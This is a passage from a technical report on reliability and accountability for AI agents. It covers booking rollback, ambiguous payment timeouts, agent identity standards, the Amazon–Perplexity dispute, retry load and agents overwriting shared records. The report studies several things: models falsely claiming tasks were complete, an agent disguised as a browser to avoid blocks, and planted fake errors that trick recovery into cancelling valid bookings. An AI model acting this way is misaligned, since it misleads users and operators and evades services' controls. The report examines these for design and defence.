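| Atomix | The developer who connects the tool | When the program abandons the task | Retail tasks completed cleanly despite faults |
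| RAC | A developer, an MCP annotation or a model | After retries and alternatives fail | Success, time and model use on service and planning tasks |

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an ordinary agent, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded 97% of the time and the ordinary agent 82%. These figures count a correct decision to hand the customer to a person as a success. In the abstract, they describe RAC as 1.5 to 8 times better in speed and model use on complex problems, but on the telecom tasks RAC averaged 58 seconds and SagaLLM 32.

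One of the tasks the researchers added closely resembles the trip. An agent has to book flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must then cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. Ordinary agents failed every time, even when given instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, none of the systems succeeded in any of their three runs.

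Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but using a stronger model clearly didn't solve the problem. RAC's rollback is ordinary code, but in this task a model had to identify the cancellation functions and their arguments. The researchers didn't report results for the same task with developer-supplied pairs, which might have worked better.

A recovery system can also do damage by compensating too often. In another added task, some machines in a factory schedule broke down permanently. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM, it made ten new plans, used five million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. With real bookings, each could have triggered a fee or a notification, so an operator should cap compensations just as it caps refunds.

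The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM. Its published code didn't run and its authors didn't reply, so Perera and colleagues repaired the code themselves. Three of the four RAC researchers work for WSO2, the software company that published RAC's code.

### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

A saga requires the program to identify which step failed, which it can't do from a timeout alone. If a payment request times out, it may never have arrived, or the service may have charged the card and the reply may have been lost. The request may also still be in a queue, in which case the charge will appear later.

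Each obvious response fails in at least one of these cases. If the program resends a payment that had already gone through, the traveller pays $1,400. If it treats the payment as failed and cancels both bookings, the traveller may have paid $700 and have no trip.

If a payment timed out, RAC would probably retry it first, because a timeout looks temporary. If the retries also timed out, RAC would start its rollback, which works from completed actions, according to its pseudocode. RAC might therefore never refund a payment that went through but was logged as failed.

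An idempotency key makes a retry safe. It is a unique string that the program attaches to a request, such as "trip-4417-payment-1". The service stores the key when it accepts the payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the earlier result instead of charging the card again.

This works only if the program uses the same key for every attempt at a payment and a new key for each new payment. Ordinary code should create the key and save it before sending the request, because a model might generate a new key for each attempt. The service also has to support keys. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a record on the operator's side can't make a service recognise duplicates.

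Keys also expire. If the travel site stores them for 24 hours and the program retries after 25, the site treats the request as new. Even before a key expires, a retry may return an out-of-date result. If someone refunded the first payment an hour ago, a retry with the same key could still report that the payment succeeded, although the trip is no longer paid for.

Without a valid key, the program can ask the service for the payment's status. A reply of "paid" is conclusive, but "no payment found" may not be. Suppose the program sends a payment at 12:00:00, times out at 12:00:30, checks the status at 12:00:35, finds nothing and sends the payment again. The first request then leaves the queue at 12:00:50, and the card is charged twice. To prevent this, the program must wait for the longest time a request can remain pending plus the longest time a payment can take to appear in status queries.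 If the service guarantees that these are at most 60 and 10 seconds, a query after 12:01:10 is conclusive.

Waiting can cost money elsewhere. If the service guarantees nothing and the hotel's free cancellation ends in an hour, the program can't both wait for certainty and keep the free cancellation. Zhu and colleagues allow the program to leave such a case unresolved. It should then give a person a list of what it knows: both bookings exist, the payment's status is unknown, the key expires tomorrow, and the hotel deadline is at 6:00. A person told only "Something went wrong" would have to reconstruct these facts and could miss the deadline.

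Restoring the agent's memory from a checkpoint after a crash can make the problem worse, because an agent returned to the moment before the payment may pay again, just as a restored agent may send its email twice. The keys and the log of calls therefore have to be stored where a restore can't overwrite them. After a restore, the program should compare the agent's memory with the log before letting the agent act.

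The hotel cancellation can also time out, which raises the same questions. It needs its own key or status query before the program can record it as complete.

### Testing recovery after missing replies

Zhu and colleagues tested how well different methods choose between these options. They wrote 20 scenarios about invoices, stock records, expired keys, delayed queries and similar problems. The visible facts in each scenario were compatible with one or more hidden situations, such as a request that had failed or was still pending, which gave 37 cases in total. A method succeeded only if the available evidence proved that the task was complete and that no pending request could still spoil it.

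A method that stopped at the first sign of trouble succeeded in two of the 37 cases, both of which were already complete at the start. Two simple sets of rules each succeeded in 28 cases, handed six to a person and left three unresolved. One set checked the status first, and the other continued with whatever steps the service's guarantees made safe.

A planner that calculated several moves ahead also succeeded in 28. It spent 188 fee units, compared with 192 for the second set of rules, but took 9.5 seconds of computing time instead of 0.14. An operator could therefore start with the simple rules, which are also easier to review.

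Two fairly small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, then made the decisions. Both received the task and the evidence, and in half of the runs they also received the planner's recommendation for the next step. A separate program checked every proposed action and blocked the unsafe ones.

| Measure | Evidence only | Evidence and recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed, out of 58 | 9 | 30 |
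| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims that the task was complete | 218 | 76 |

Without the recommendation, about 79% of the proposals were unsafe. None caused harm because the program blocked them, so an operator shouldn't let a model like this choose on its own between retrying and cancelling. Larger models might do better, but the study didn't test any.

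The recommendation helped in only eight of the 19 kinds of scenario in this part of the study, including those with expired keys. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether recommendations from the simple rules would have helped as much. They probably would have, since the rules had matched the planner.

All the services were simulated, and the planner and the rules had a full description of how each one could behave, including how long pending requests might take. A real operator usually has less information. For a travel site, it might be only a page of documentation that doesn't mention pending requests, and more of the 37 cases would then probably be handed to a person.

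Recovery is another reason for an operator to count duplicate payments in the release test. If the program pays twice and then refunds one payment, the final balance looks correct, but the traveller was $700 short until the refund and may have paid an overdraft fee.

### Agents that repair their own mistakes

The systems above mostly react to errors that software reports. If an agent books a hotel in the wrong city, it gets a normal confirmation, and nothing triggers a compensation unless someone notices the mistake. RAC lets developers define checks for such mistakes, and SagaLLM has agents that check for them. It would be simplest if the agent noticed the mistake and went back on its own.

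*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard can recover from wrong actions. Its method, RETRACE, uses realistic computer tasks from two collections, OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena. The researchers first recorded an agent completing a task, and kept the recording only if replaying the same actions worked every time. They then chose a point partway through, led the agent off course with a few wrong actions, and let it try to return.

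They counted the agent as having recovered if the screen at the chosen point looked right and the task succeeded when they replayed the rest of the original actions. A screenshot alone can mislead because the agent may have changed a hidden configuration file. However, the combined test was only slightly better than GPT-5.4 at matching human judgments, with a win rate of 54%.

Without special instructions, agents rarely returned to an earlier state. When the researchers gave them a picture of that state, some context and an explicit instruction to return to it, the success rate rose more than tenfold. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, the agents must have recovered less than 10% of the time without this help. The increase suggests that they had some ability to recover but didn't use it. It doesn't mean that they recover reliably, and Bang and colleagues found that a poor recovery can push a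 task further off course.

In a separate experiment, the researchers took OSWorld tasks that an agent called EvoCUA-32B had failed, returned the computer to an earlier state, and let the agent continue from there. The agent succeeded more often this way than when it restarted from the beginning, especially if it had only a few attempts. But the researchers could restore that computer perfectly, which nobody can do with an outside system such as an airline's.

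An operator can use both results by saving earlier states in software, as YoloFS does for files, and telling the agent explicitly when to return to one.

The user also needs to know what a recovery won't undo. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an interface that marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it lists the steps it would restore and the effects it can't offset automatically. In a study, 37 participants reported more control over recovery and more trust with TaskVM than with a chat interface. Both interfaces replayed the same recorded runs, so the agent's actions and their results were identical and only the participants' perceptions differed. The labels have to be correct, because a user who trusts a wrong one may approve a booking that can't be cancelled.

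*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found that they deal more with collecting and retrieving information than with controlling or recovering it. It calls rollback "the rarest capability". The review covers agents' memories and permissions as well as actions such as bookings and payments.

Ding and colleagues also list rollback among the ways to attack an agent. An attacker who plants a fake error message might get a recovery program that cancels mistaken bookings to cancel a valid one. The recovery program, not the agent, should therefore have permission to cancel, and it should cancel only bookings that its own log shows the agent made during the failed task.

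## Identifying agents and tracing their actions

When a hotel's website receives a request to cancel a room, the hotel may need to know whether an agent sent the request, whom the agent is acting for, and whether that person has allowed the agent to cancel bookings. If the cancellation was a mistake, the hotel also needs to know whom to contact and what else the agent changed.

### Why network addresses and browser names are not enough

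Most web requests include a User-Agent, a line of text that names the browser or program. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that anyone can copy another program's User-Agent. Even an honest agent may use a browser's name, because some websites display properly only for browsers they recognise.

A request also comes from an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Many agents run on rented cloud computers, so the address may identify only the cloud company. An operator can buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may have a bad reputation because of an earlier owner. An agent in the traveller's own browser uses the same address as the traveller.

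An agent and a website could instead share a secret, such as an API key. This works for a few websites, but an agent that visits thousands can't arrange a secret with each one.

### One signed request

Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, want agents to sign their requests. Their method, Web Bot Auth, uses a pair of keys. The private key creates signatures, and the public key can check them but can't create them. If a travel company operates the agent that wants to cancel the room, a signed request works as follows:

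1. The company keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed location on its website.
2. The agent's program prepares the request and chooses which parts to sign. It must include the hotel's domain name or the full web address of the request, the address of the key directory, the times when the signature starts and expires, and a fingerprint of the public key.
3. The program signs these parts with the private key. It adds the signature, the list of signed parts and the directory's address to the request.
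4. The hotel's server downloads the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the key that matches the fingerprint.
5. The server uses this key to check the signature against the request it received, and confirms that the signature hasn't expired.

The server may verify the signature, find it invalid, or be unable to determine whether it is valid, for example because the travel company's website is down. Meunier and Major recommend treating the third case as neither a success nor a failure.

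The hotel's server has to record which directory each key came from. Otherwise, an attacker could get the server to store a key from the attacker's own website, then sign a request with that key and name the travel company's directory in it. The server would find a key that matches the signature and attribute the request to the travel company, which would have no way to notice.

### What a valid signature leaves unproved

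A valid signature shows that someone with a key from the travel company's directory signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major say explicitly that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. All the company's customers can share one key, so the hotel doesn't learn which traveller is involved.

The signature may not cover the cancellation. If it covers only the hotel's domain name, anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to any other request to the hotel until it expires. They would still need the traveller's login to cancel a room, but the hotel would blame the travel company. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and that agents also sign the type of request and the page it is for.

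If the booking number is in the body of the request, the signature covers it only if the program adds a fingerprint of the body and signs that too. The draft doesn't require this, because most automated requests only read pages. An operator whose agent cancels bookings or makes payments should do it anyway.

A thief with the private key can sign as the company. The company can remove the stolen key from its directory, but hotels that have saved the old directory will keep accepting the key until they download a new one. In the draft's example, that can take a day.

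### How far the standard has come

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a Web Bot Auth working group in October 2025. The group's page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, gives April 2026 as the deadline for submitting the main standards for approval and August 2026 for practical guidance. The group missed the April deadline. Meunier and Major's text became an official working-group draft only on September 1, 2026, and can still change.

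Free code for the method exists in several languages, so programmers can already use it. The explainer *web-bot-auth*, on a personal blog, lists Cloudflare among the services that verify signatures. Cloudflare's support matters because the company handles traffic for many websites, but it doesn't show how many agents sign their requests. The draft and the group's page give no adoption figures, and Meunier and Major write that most web requests carry no signature.

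The group's work covers websites made for people. Its charter leaves out APIs, connections between agents, and proof of who the user is, so the hotel needs another way to find out whom the agent is acting for.

### Showing whom an agent acts for

If the hotel has an API, the traveller can let the agent manage bookings through OAuth, but the token doesn't necessarily identify the agent that uses it. An existing OAuth extension lets a token name both the user and the program acting for them. However, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that current standards don't define a consistent way to do this across organisations. A hotel may therefore misread a token from a travel company that identifies them differently.

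Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed adding the agent's name to the request for permission, so that the traveller approves that particular agent, and requiring the agent to prove its identity before it receives the token. Their draft has expired.

Delegation is harder to trace when agents pass work to other agents. If the travel company's agent hands the hotel booking to a second agent, the hotel needs evidence of both steps, and the second agent shouldn't get more authority than the first. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), also an early draft, describes how to combine several OAuth extensions for such chains and include evidence of the user's consent.

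The IETF expanded the scope of its OAuth group in mid-2026 to cover agents that act for users, including across organisations. The new charter, IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), sets dates for three other documents but none for the work on agents.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that existing standards cover most of what operators need to identify agents and trace their actions. Each agent would have one stable identifier and short-lived credentials tied to it by a cryptographic key. The language model would never have access to the credentials. They advise against permanent API keys, which don't identify the agent and are hard to replace. An IETF group on the identity of running programs adopted the draft, and a successor draft replaced it in September 2026.

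The table shows what each kind of evidence tells the hotel.

| Evidence | Did an agent send it? | For whom? | With what authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Sometimes a clue | Unknown | Unknown |
| User-Agent | Only a claim | Unknown | Unknown |
| Web Bot Auth signature | A holder of the company's key signed it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Traveller's login in a browser | Unknown | The account holder | Everything the account can do |
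| OAuth token that names user and agent | Yes, if the agent also proves its identity | The named user | The listed permissions |

Even the last row doesn't prove that the traveller wanted this room cancelled, because a token that permits cancellations is still valid when the agent has misunderstood its instructions. For an expensive booking, the hotel can ask the traveller to confirm.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

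A service may know whose account an agent is using and still object to the agent. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly accessing customer accounts, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon also claims Perplexity agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024 and later resumed it with the agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

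In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the US law against computer hacking. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban. To win under that law, Amazon has to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation. The court decided that Perplexity's users had accessed them, using Comet as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to succeed. It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

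On September 10, the appeals court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court. The appeals court ruled only on a temporary ban and on whether Amazon was likely to win under hacking laws, so Rijo goes too far in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) by writing that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The reported reasoning doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents, so Amazon can presumably still try to block them by technical means.

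Better identification wouldn't have settled this dispute. Amazon could have used a signature to recognize Comet's requests and block them. An OAuth token wouldn't have helped Perplexity either, because Amazon would have had to issue it, whereas Comet needed only the customer's login.

The ruling also doesn't decide who pays if Comet orders the wrong television. The customer gave the instruction, and Perplexity built and ran the agent, so a log should identify both.

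### Responsible parties and separate channels

Chan and colleagues propose connecting agents to a person or company that can be held accountable for them, much as a license plate connects a car to its driver. In this process, called identity binding, somebody verifies the identity of the person or company and then links it to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and disclose it only to authorised parties, for example in a lawsuit.

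They also propose an ID for each running copy of an agent, since two copies can have different users and tools. The ID could include certificates, which are verified claims about, for example, which tools the agent can use or how much it may do alone. A certifier could later withdraw them. Web Bot Auth identifies agents less specifically, because one directory can serve every copy of an agent. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would add a public description of an agent's purpose and expected number of requests. The operator would write this description, so a hotel should treat it as an unverified claim.

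An agent channel separates agents' traffic from everyone else's. A hotel, for example, could give agents an API with its own limits, a preview of cancellation fees and a confirmation step. If agents started cancelling rooms by mistake, the hotel could close the channel while people kept booking on the website. Many services already have APIs that could work this way. But an agent that looks like a person can still use the ordinary website, so the channel has to offer agents something better, such as prices in a format they can read reliably.

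Incident reports would let people and other agents notify someone when an agent causes harm. A hotel that finds 30 strange cancellations could send their reference numbers to the operator, who could stop the agent before it reached other hotels.

Chan and colleagues concede that agent IDs, unlike oversight layers, are useful only if other parties recognise them, so an operator gains little from being the first to adopt one.

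### Finding everything one agent did

Patil and colleagues propose a session or transaction identifier that would let a service find everything one agent did and reverse it. Suppose a faulty agent changes 40 bookings at a hotel chain in one afternoon, while guests and staff change 900 others. If the agent's requests share an identifier, the chain can list the 40. Without one, staff have to search by account and time, and may undo changes that guests made themselves.

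Reversing the 40 changes is harder than finding them, because of the later-writer problem and because the chain may have resold some of the rooms. The chain should require anyone who asks for the reversal to prove they have authority over those bookings. If the identifier alone were enough, anyone who saw it in an email could cancel a stranger's changes.

The agent could send the identifier in a part of the request that it signs, which Web Bot Auth allows. It should use a different identifier for each service, since a shared one would let the hotel, the airline and the car rental company combine their records of the same traveller. The operator can keep a private list that links the identifiers.

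Most of the work since 2024 has been on the operator's side. Atomix and RAC, for example, keep records of an agent's calls so that the operator's program can compensate for them. The IETF's OAuth group plans to submit a standard for "transaction tokens" in December 2026. These carry details of a request between the systems that handle it, which would help a company trace the request but not reverse it.

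### What a log entry has to contain

Suppose the agent cancels the room on October 12, and a second guest on the booking arrives on November 23 to find the hotel full. By then, nobody remembers the task, and the operator may have changed the model twice. Any explanation from the agent would be a guess, as it was at PocketOS. The operator needs an entry like this one.

| Information | Example | What it helps to establish |
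|---|---|---|
| Time and identifiers | October 12, 14:03:22 UTC; task 4417, call 9 | The order of events and which calls belong together |
| Agent | Copy 82, with the versions of its model, prompt and tools | Whether other tasks had the same fault |
| People responsible | User's account number; travel company | Who gave the instruction and who runs the agent |
| Authority | Token's reference number, permissions and expiry | Whether the agent was allowed to cancel |
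| Approval | The person, the time and the exact text shown, or "none" | Whether anyone had a chance to stop it |
| Inputs | The user's instruction and an email the agent had read | Whether the cause was a misunderstanding or prompt injection |
| Call | Cancel booking H-203, with its idempotency key | What the agent requested |
| Result | The hotel's reply and the booking before and after | What changed and what to restore |
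| Repairs | Links to later refunds or new bookings | What has already been put right |

The program should write the first part of the entry before it sends the request and add the result afterward. If it waits for a reply and none comes, the log may omit the call that caused the problem. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log. The log should contain the token's reference number and never the token itself, because a leaked token would give a thief access. Patil and colleagues also consider it critical to record every access to users' credentials in companies where an agent manages them for many users.

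An operator that deletes logs after 30 days would have nothing left by November 23. For bookings, the operator has to keep the log until some time after the stay. The operator can store the private emails in the log separately, let fewer people open them, and keep only a reference and a fingerprint in the main log.

The hotel needs its own log too, since it can't rely on the travel company to keep evidence against itself. It should save the public key with the signed request, because companies replace their keys regularly and the October key might no longer be in the directory. The key in the draft's example is valid for only 30 days. If the signature didn't cover the body of the request, the saved copy doesn't prove which booking the agent asked to cancel.

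### How an outsider could contest an action

The second guest never used the agent and has no contract with the travel company. Chan and colleagues' incident reports would give her a way to complain, but someone also has to be able to act on the complaint. A workable procedure might look like this:

1. The hotel notifies everyone named on the booking as soon as it receives the cancellation. The message gives a reference number and a deadline for objecting.
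2. The guest objects to the hotel, which can find the request by its reference number. She doesn't have to know who made the agent.
3. The hotel and the travel company stop their systems from deleting the relevant logs, and the hotel keeps the room free for a short time if it can.
4. A person with permission to restore the booking compares the logs and decides. If the room is gone, that person can offer another room or a refund.
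5. The guest receives the reason in writing, together with the name of the company responsible and a way to appeal.

She doesn't need to see the whole log, which contains the traveller's private messages. The hotel also shouldn't reverse a cancellation automatically whenever someone objects, because a competitor could use false reports to disrupt an agent's work.

The early notice is the most useful step, since on October 12 the hotel could probably still have restored the room. It also works if the hotel never finds out that an agent was involved.

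### Objections to identifying agents

Identifying agents reduces their users' privacy. Meunier and Major write that agents meant to stay anonymous should not use their protocol. They recommend keys that represent a company or a role, because websites could use a key tied to one person to track that person. A company key protects the customers of a large travel company well. But if someone runs an agent at home with their own key, every website the agent visits can recognise them by it, and the protocol offers no anonymous alternative.

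Large intermediaries could also become gatekeepers. Cloudflare helped write the draft, checks signatures for its customers and sells bot management. If it blocked unfamiliar agents by default, a new operator could lose access to much of the web. The protocol doesn't require gatekeepers. Anyone can publish a key without registering, a website can check signatures itself, and the charter tells the group to avoid bottlenecks. However, small websites are likely to accept their provider's defaults, which the standard doesn't govern.

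Agents that identify themselves are also easier to block, so an operator might prefer to disguise its agent, as Comet's operator did if Amazon's account is accurate. Meunier and Major let each website decide how to treat signed requests, so operators will probably sign only if websites give them something in return, such as higher limits or fewer tests to prove they are human. A hotel that wants agents to sign their requests should at least treat them no worse than unidentified bots.

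Finally, signatures don't help identify agents that don't sign. The working group's charter excludes methods for detecting such agents, and Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, since people's requests don't have one either. A dishonest operator can also sign, misbehave, and start again with a new web address.

A service can still require more proof for actions that could do harm. The hotel might let anyone look up prices but ask for a token or a fresh confirmation before cancelling a room. An agent that controls the traveller's browser and email could get past both checks. The hotel therefore has to apply its notices, spending limits and cancellation delays to every request, whether or not it appears to come from a person.

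## What changes when many agents use the same services

A release test normally gives one agent its own copy of the services. In use, the agent shares them with thousands of others, which can cause problems the test doesn't show. The agents may send more requests than a service can handle, and if the service slows down, their retries add to the load. They can also overwrite each other's changes. Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake on the same day.

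### How much load agents create

In Prince's camera example, repeated by Thubron, an agent visits 5,000 websites for a task in which a person would visit five. If 1,000 people used such agents, websites would get 5 million visits instead of 5,000. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

An experiment at Microsoft suggests that many agents search narrowly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents ordered meals for up to 100 customers from up to 300 restaurants, each represented by its own agent. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the restaurants in their search results, however many the search returned. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them. Newer models may search more widely.

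GitHub, where programmers store and share code, provides better evidence from real use. In October 2025 it began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February it had decided it needed to design for 30 times its scale at the time, mainly because of software development with agents (GitHub, 2026). Commits rose from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion in August, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). These totals don't separate agents' commits from people's, and GitHub sells coding agents itself. Still, the number of programmers can't have doubled in four months, so automation probably explains much of the growth.

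A single action can also create work in many places. When an agent proposes a code change, GitHub may have to update its storage, search, permissions, notifications and several databases. On August 17, traffic reached a new peak and a component in one data centre failed to scale with it, causing an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes. GitHub has added a lot of hardware this year, but it still had eight incidents in October, compared with nine in May and five in August (Oleksy, 2026, *GitHub availability report*).

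People also blame agents for outages without evidence. In November 2026, failures at JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Microsoft Outlook within a few days led to online speculation about AI agents. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking, and the causes the companies gave were mostly unrelated. Users in the US sent nearly 6 million problem reports that week, the most in a year, but there were only three major outages in 30 days, compared with a typical five. AI may have contributed indirectly, because it speeds up coding and can leave reviewers with more code than they can check, but nobody has shown that this caused any of the November outages.

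### How retries multiply

Suppose an agent's request to a hotel passes through the agent's program, a software library and the travel company's gateway, and each of them tries up to three times. If the hotel's server is down, one request becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Someone who checks only one layer will see a reasonable limit of three. If the model responds to the error by calling the tool again, the total rises to 54.

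Retries add the most load when the service is least able to handle it. If a share f of attempts fails, failures are independent, and each call is tried at most 27 times, the average number of requests per call is (1−f²⁷)/(1−f).

| Attempts that fail | Average requests sent for each original request |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| All | 27 |

During the August 17 outage, slow replies triggered a bug in the code editor VS Code that made it repeatedly request login tokens for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Requests to the token service rose from 7,000–9,000 per second to 70,000–100,000, according to GitHub's incident report (2026). Engineers reduced the retries, blocked token requests and then gradually let the traffic back in. The surge came from ordinary client software rather than a decision by any agent, but agents rely on the same kind of software.

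Retries can also block useful work. In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) describes machines that received already revoked jobs. The machines kept retrying these jobs instead of picking up valid ones, so the backlog grew.

One remedy is to let only one layer retry, which limits the example above to three requests. Another is a retry budget, which caps retries as a share of normal traffic. With a 10% budget, even a complete outage raises the load by only 10%. GitHub is introducing retry limits and budgets between its services. Retries of payments and bookings also need idempotency keys, whatever the load.

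Random waiting times spread out retries when many agents fail at once. If 10,000 agents lose their connection at noon and all retry after exactly ten seconds, the service gets 10,000 requests in one second. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to a minute, the service gets about 167 requests per second. Most programs also wait longer after each failure, which is called backoff. The program that runs the model should enforce the wait, because a model that reads "try again later" may try again immediately.

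Backoff works only if the program detects that the service is overloaded. GitHub (2026) explains in its report for May that its system for creating virtual machines hit an internal rate limit on May 5, but the response code the system received didn't trigger its backoff.

### Rate limits and automatic cut-offs

A service can protect itself with rate limits but, as with spending caps, limiting each agent separately isn't enough. The service also needs a limit for each operator and one for all traffic. Signed requests make the operator's limit easier to enforce, since a hotel can count every request signed with the travel company's keys.

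Crude limits also block legitimate users. When crawling bots overloaded a news site, its hosting provider blocked one User-Agent, according to The Decoder's *Sorry for the outages*. This reduced the load but also locked out some readers. Limits can also hinder repairs. In August, GitHub had to raise some of its internal limits to clear a backlog.

A circuit breaker automatically stops requests to a service when too many fail, waits, and then lets a few through to test whether the service has recovered. GitHub had no circuit breaker for the part of its system that failed on August 26. Engineers had to slow the incoming work by hand, and the first limit they set was slightly too high, so it did not protect the database.

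An operator can use the same method to stop its own agents, for example by halting all refunds when the hourly total reaches three times its normal value. But a cut-off can also stop something essential. On May 26, GitHub's automated account review suspended the account that its own Actions service uses to run jobs, and no newly queued job could start for 96 minutes. GitHub has since listed the service accounts that automated systems can't suspend. An operator's cut-off should likewise leave the program that compensates for failed tasks running, or a traveller could be left with a flight and no way to cancel it.

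### When two agents change the same record

Suppose a shop has 10 lamps in stock, and two agents read that number at the same time. One sells three lamps and writes 7, then the other sells two and writes 8. Only 5 lamps are left, but the record shows 8, and neither agent gets an error. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a small test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry. In each of the 20 trials, some of their changes disappeared silently. The test was set up to cause conflicts, so it doesn't show how common they are in practice.

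Version numbers prevent this error. If both agents read version 12 of the record, the first asks the database to write 7 only if the record is still at version 12. The write succeeds, and the record moves to version 13. The database then refuses the second agent's write, which also requires version 12. The second agent reads the new value of 7, subtracts its two lamps and writes 5.

An agent has to know what changed before it can correct its plan. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system that assigns version numbers to shared files. When STORM rejects a change, it returns the current file, the differences since the agent last read it, and a list of other files that have changed since the agent read them. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep blocking each other.

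The check has to cover everything an agent's decision relied on, not just the record it changes. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a working cluster of servers. Agent A had to repair three services that were running a faulty version of their software. Agent B had to make a trial copy of one of those services, and the copy would later receive a little live traffic.

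1. Agent A listed the services and found the three faulty ones.
2. After 4.5 seconds, agent B read which version the original service was running.
3. After 6.1 seconds, agent B created the copy with that version, which was still the faulty one.
4. After 8.2 seconds, agent A repaired the three services on its list. The copy wasn't on the list, because it hadn't existed when A made it.

Both agents reported success, and the faulty copy remained. The agents never changed the same object, so a version check on only the changed objects would have found no conflict. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version.

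Lyu and colleagues tested several remedies on ten workloads designed to produce conflicts. Without coordination, 13% of trials ended correctly. A lock prevents conflicts by reserving an object until an agent has finished with it. But agents can hold locks for minutes, and two agents can each wait forever for the other's lock (a deadlock). Another method lets agents work freely, checks at the end whether anything they read has changed, and restarts the whole task if so. CoAgent, the researchers' own system, notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent then judges whether the change matters and repairs only the affected steps.

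| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Check at the end and restart | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83 times the model use |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Correctness within 5% of one agent at a time, and 1.15 times the model use |

CoAgent depends on the model's judgment. In 5% of trials with an inexpensive model, an agent misjudged whether a change was relevant. That error rate may be acceptable for edits to a draft, but a strict check in ordinary code is safer for payments, even if it restarts some tasks unnecessarily.

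Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports similar trouble with locks at the company behind Cursor. Twenty agents with locks got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Version checks were more robust, but agents using them avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Most of the problems disappeared when Cursor assigned some agents to plan the work and gave each of the others one task to complete. Hundreds of agents could then change the same code with few conflicts. This is a company's account of its own product, without a controlled comparison, but the method is easy to copy. A shop can assign each order to a single agent, though the stock count would still need a version check.

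### Undoing one agent's work without damaging another's

Suppose one agent sells three lamps and another sells two, correctly reducing the stock from 10 to 5, and the sale of three then turns out to be a mistake. Restoring the 10 saved before that sale would also erase the other agent's sale, which is the later-writer problem again. Adding three to the current stock gives the correct 8, because these changes are commutative, meaning they give the same total in any order.

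A mistake is harder to repair if another agent has acted on it. If one agent wrongly sets an item's stock to zero and a second cancels 20 orders in response, correcting the stock doesn't restore the orders. The operator has to find every agent that read the wrong number, so the log must record what agents read as well as what they changed.

CoAgent deals with some of these cases by registering an undo action before each change. If two changes happen in the wrong order, it undoes them and reapplies them in the right order. This depends on each tool having a working undo action.

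A single fault in a shared service can damage many projects. On April 23, 2026, a bug in GitHub's merge queue, which combines code changes from several people, made some merges reverse earlier ones. It affected 2,092 proposed changes in 658 projects. GitHub still had every original commit, but couldn't safely repair all the projects automatically. Agents didn't cause this, but an operator whose agents share records faces the same difficulty in repairing them.

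### When agents fail together

Suppose an operator runs N agents, and each has a probability q of a serious failure on any given day. The average number of failures is Nq, whether or not the agents tend to fail together. The variance, which measures how much the number changes from day to day, is

Nq(1−q)[1+(N−1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two agents always fail on the same days. The formula comes from adding up the variance of each agent, q(1−q), and the covariance of each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs, ρq(1−q).

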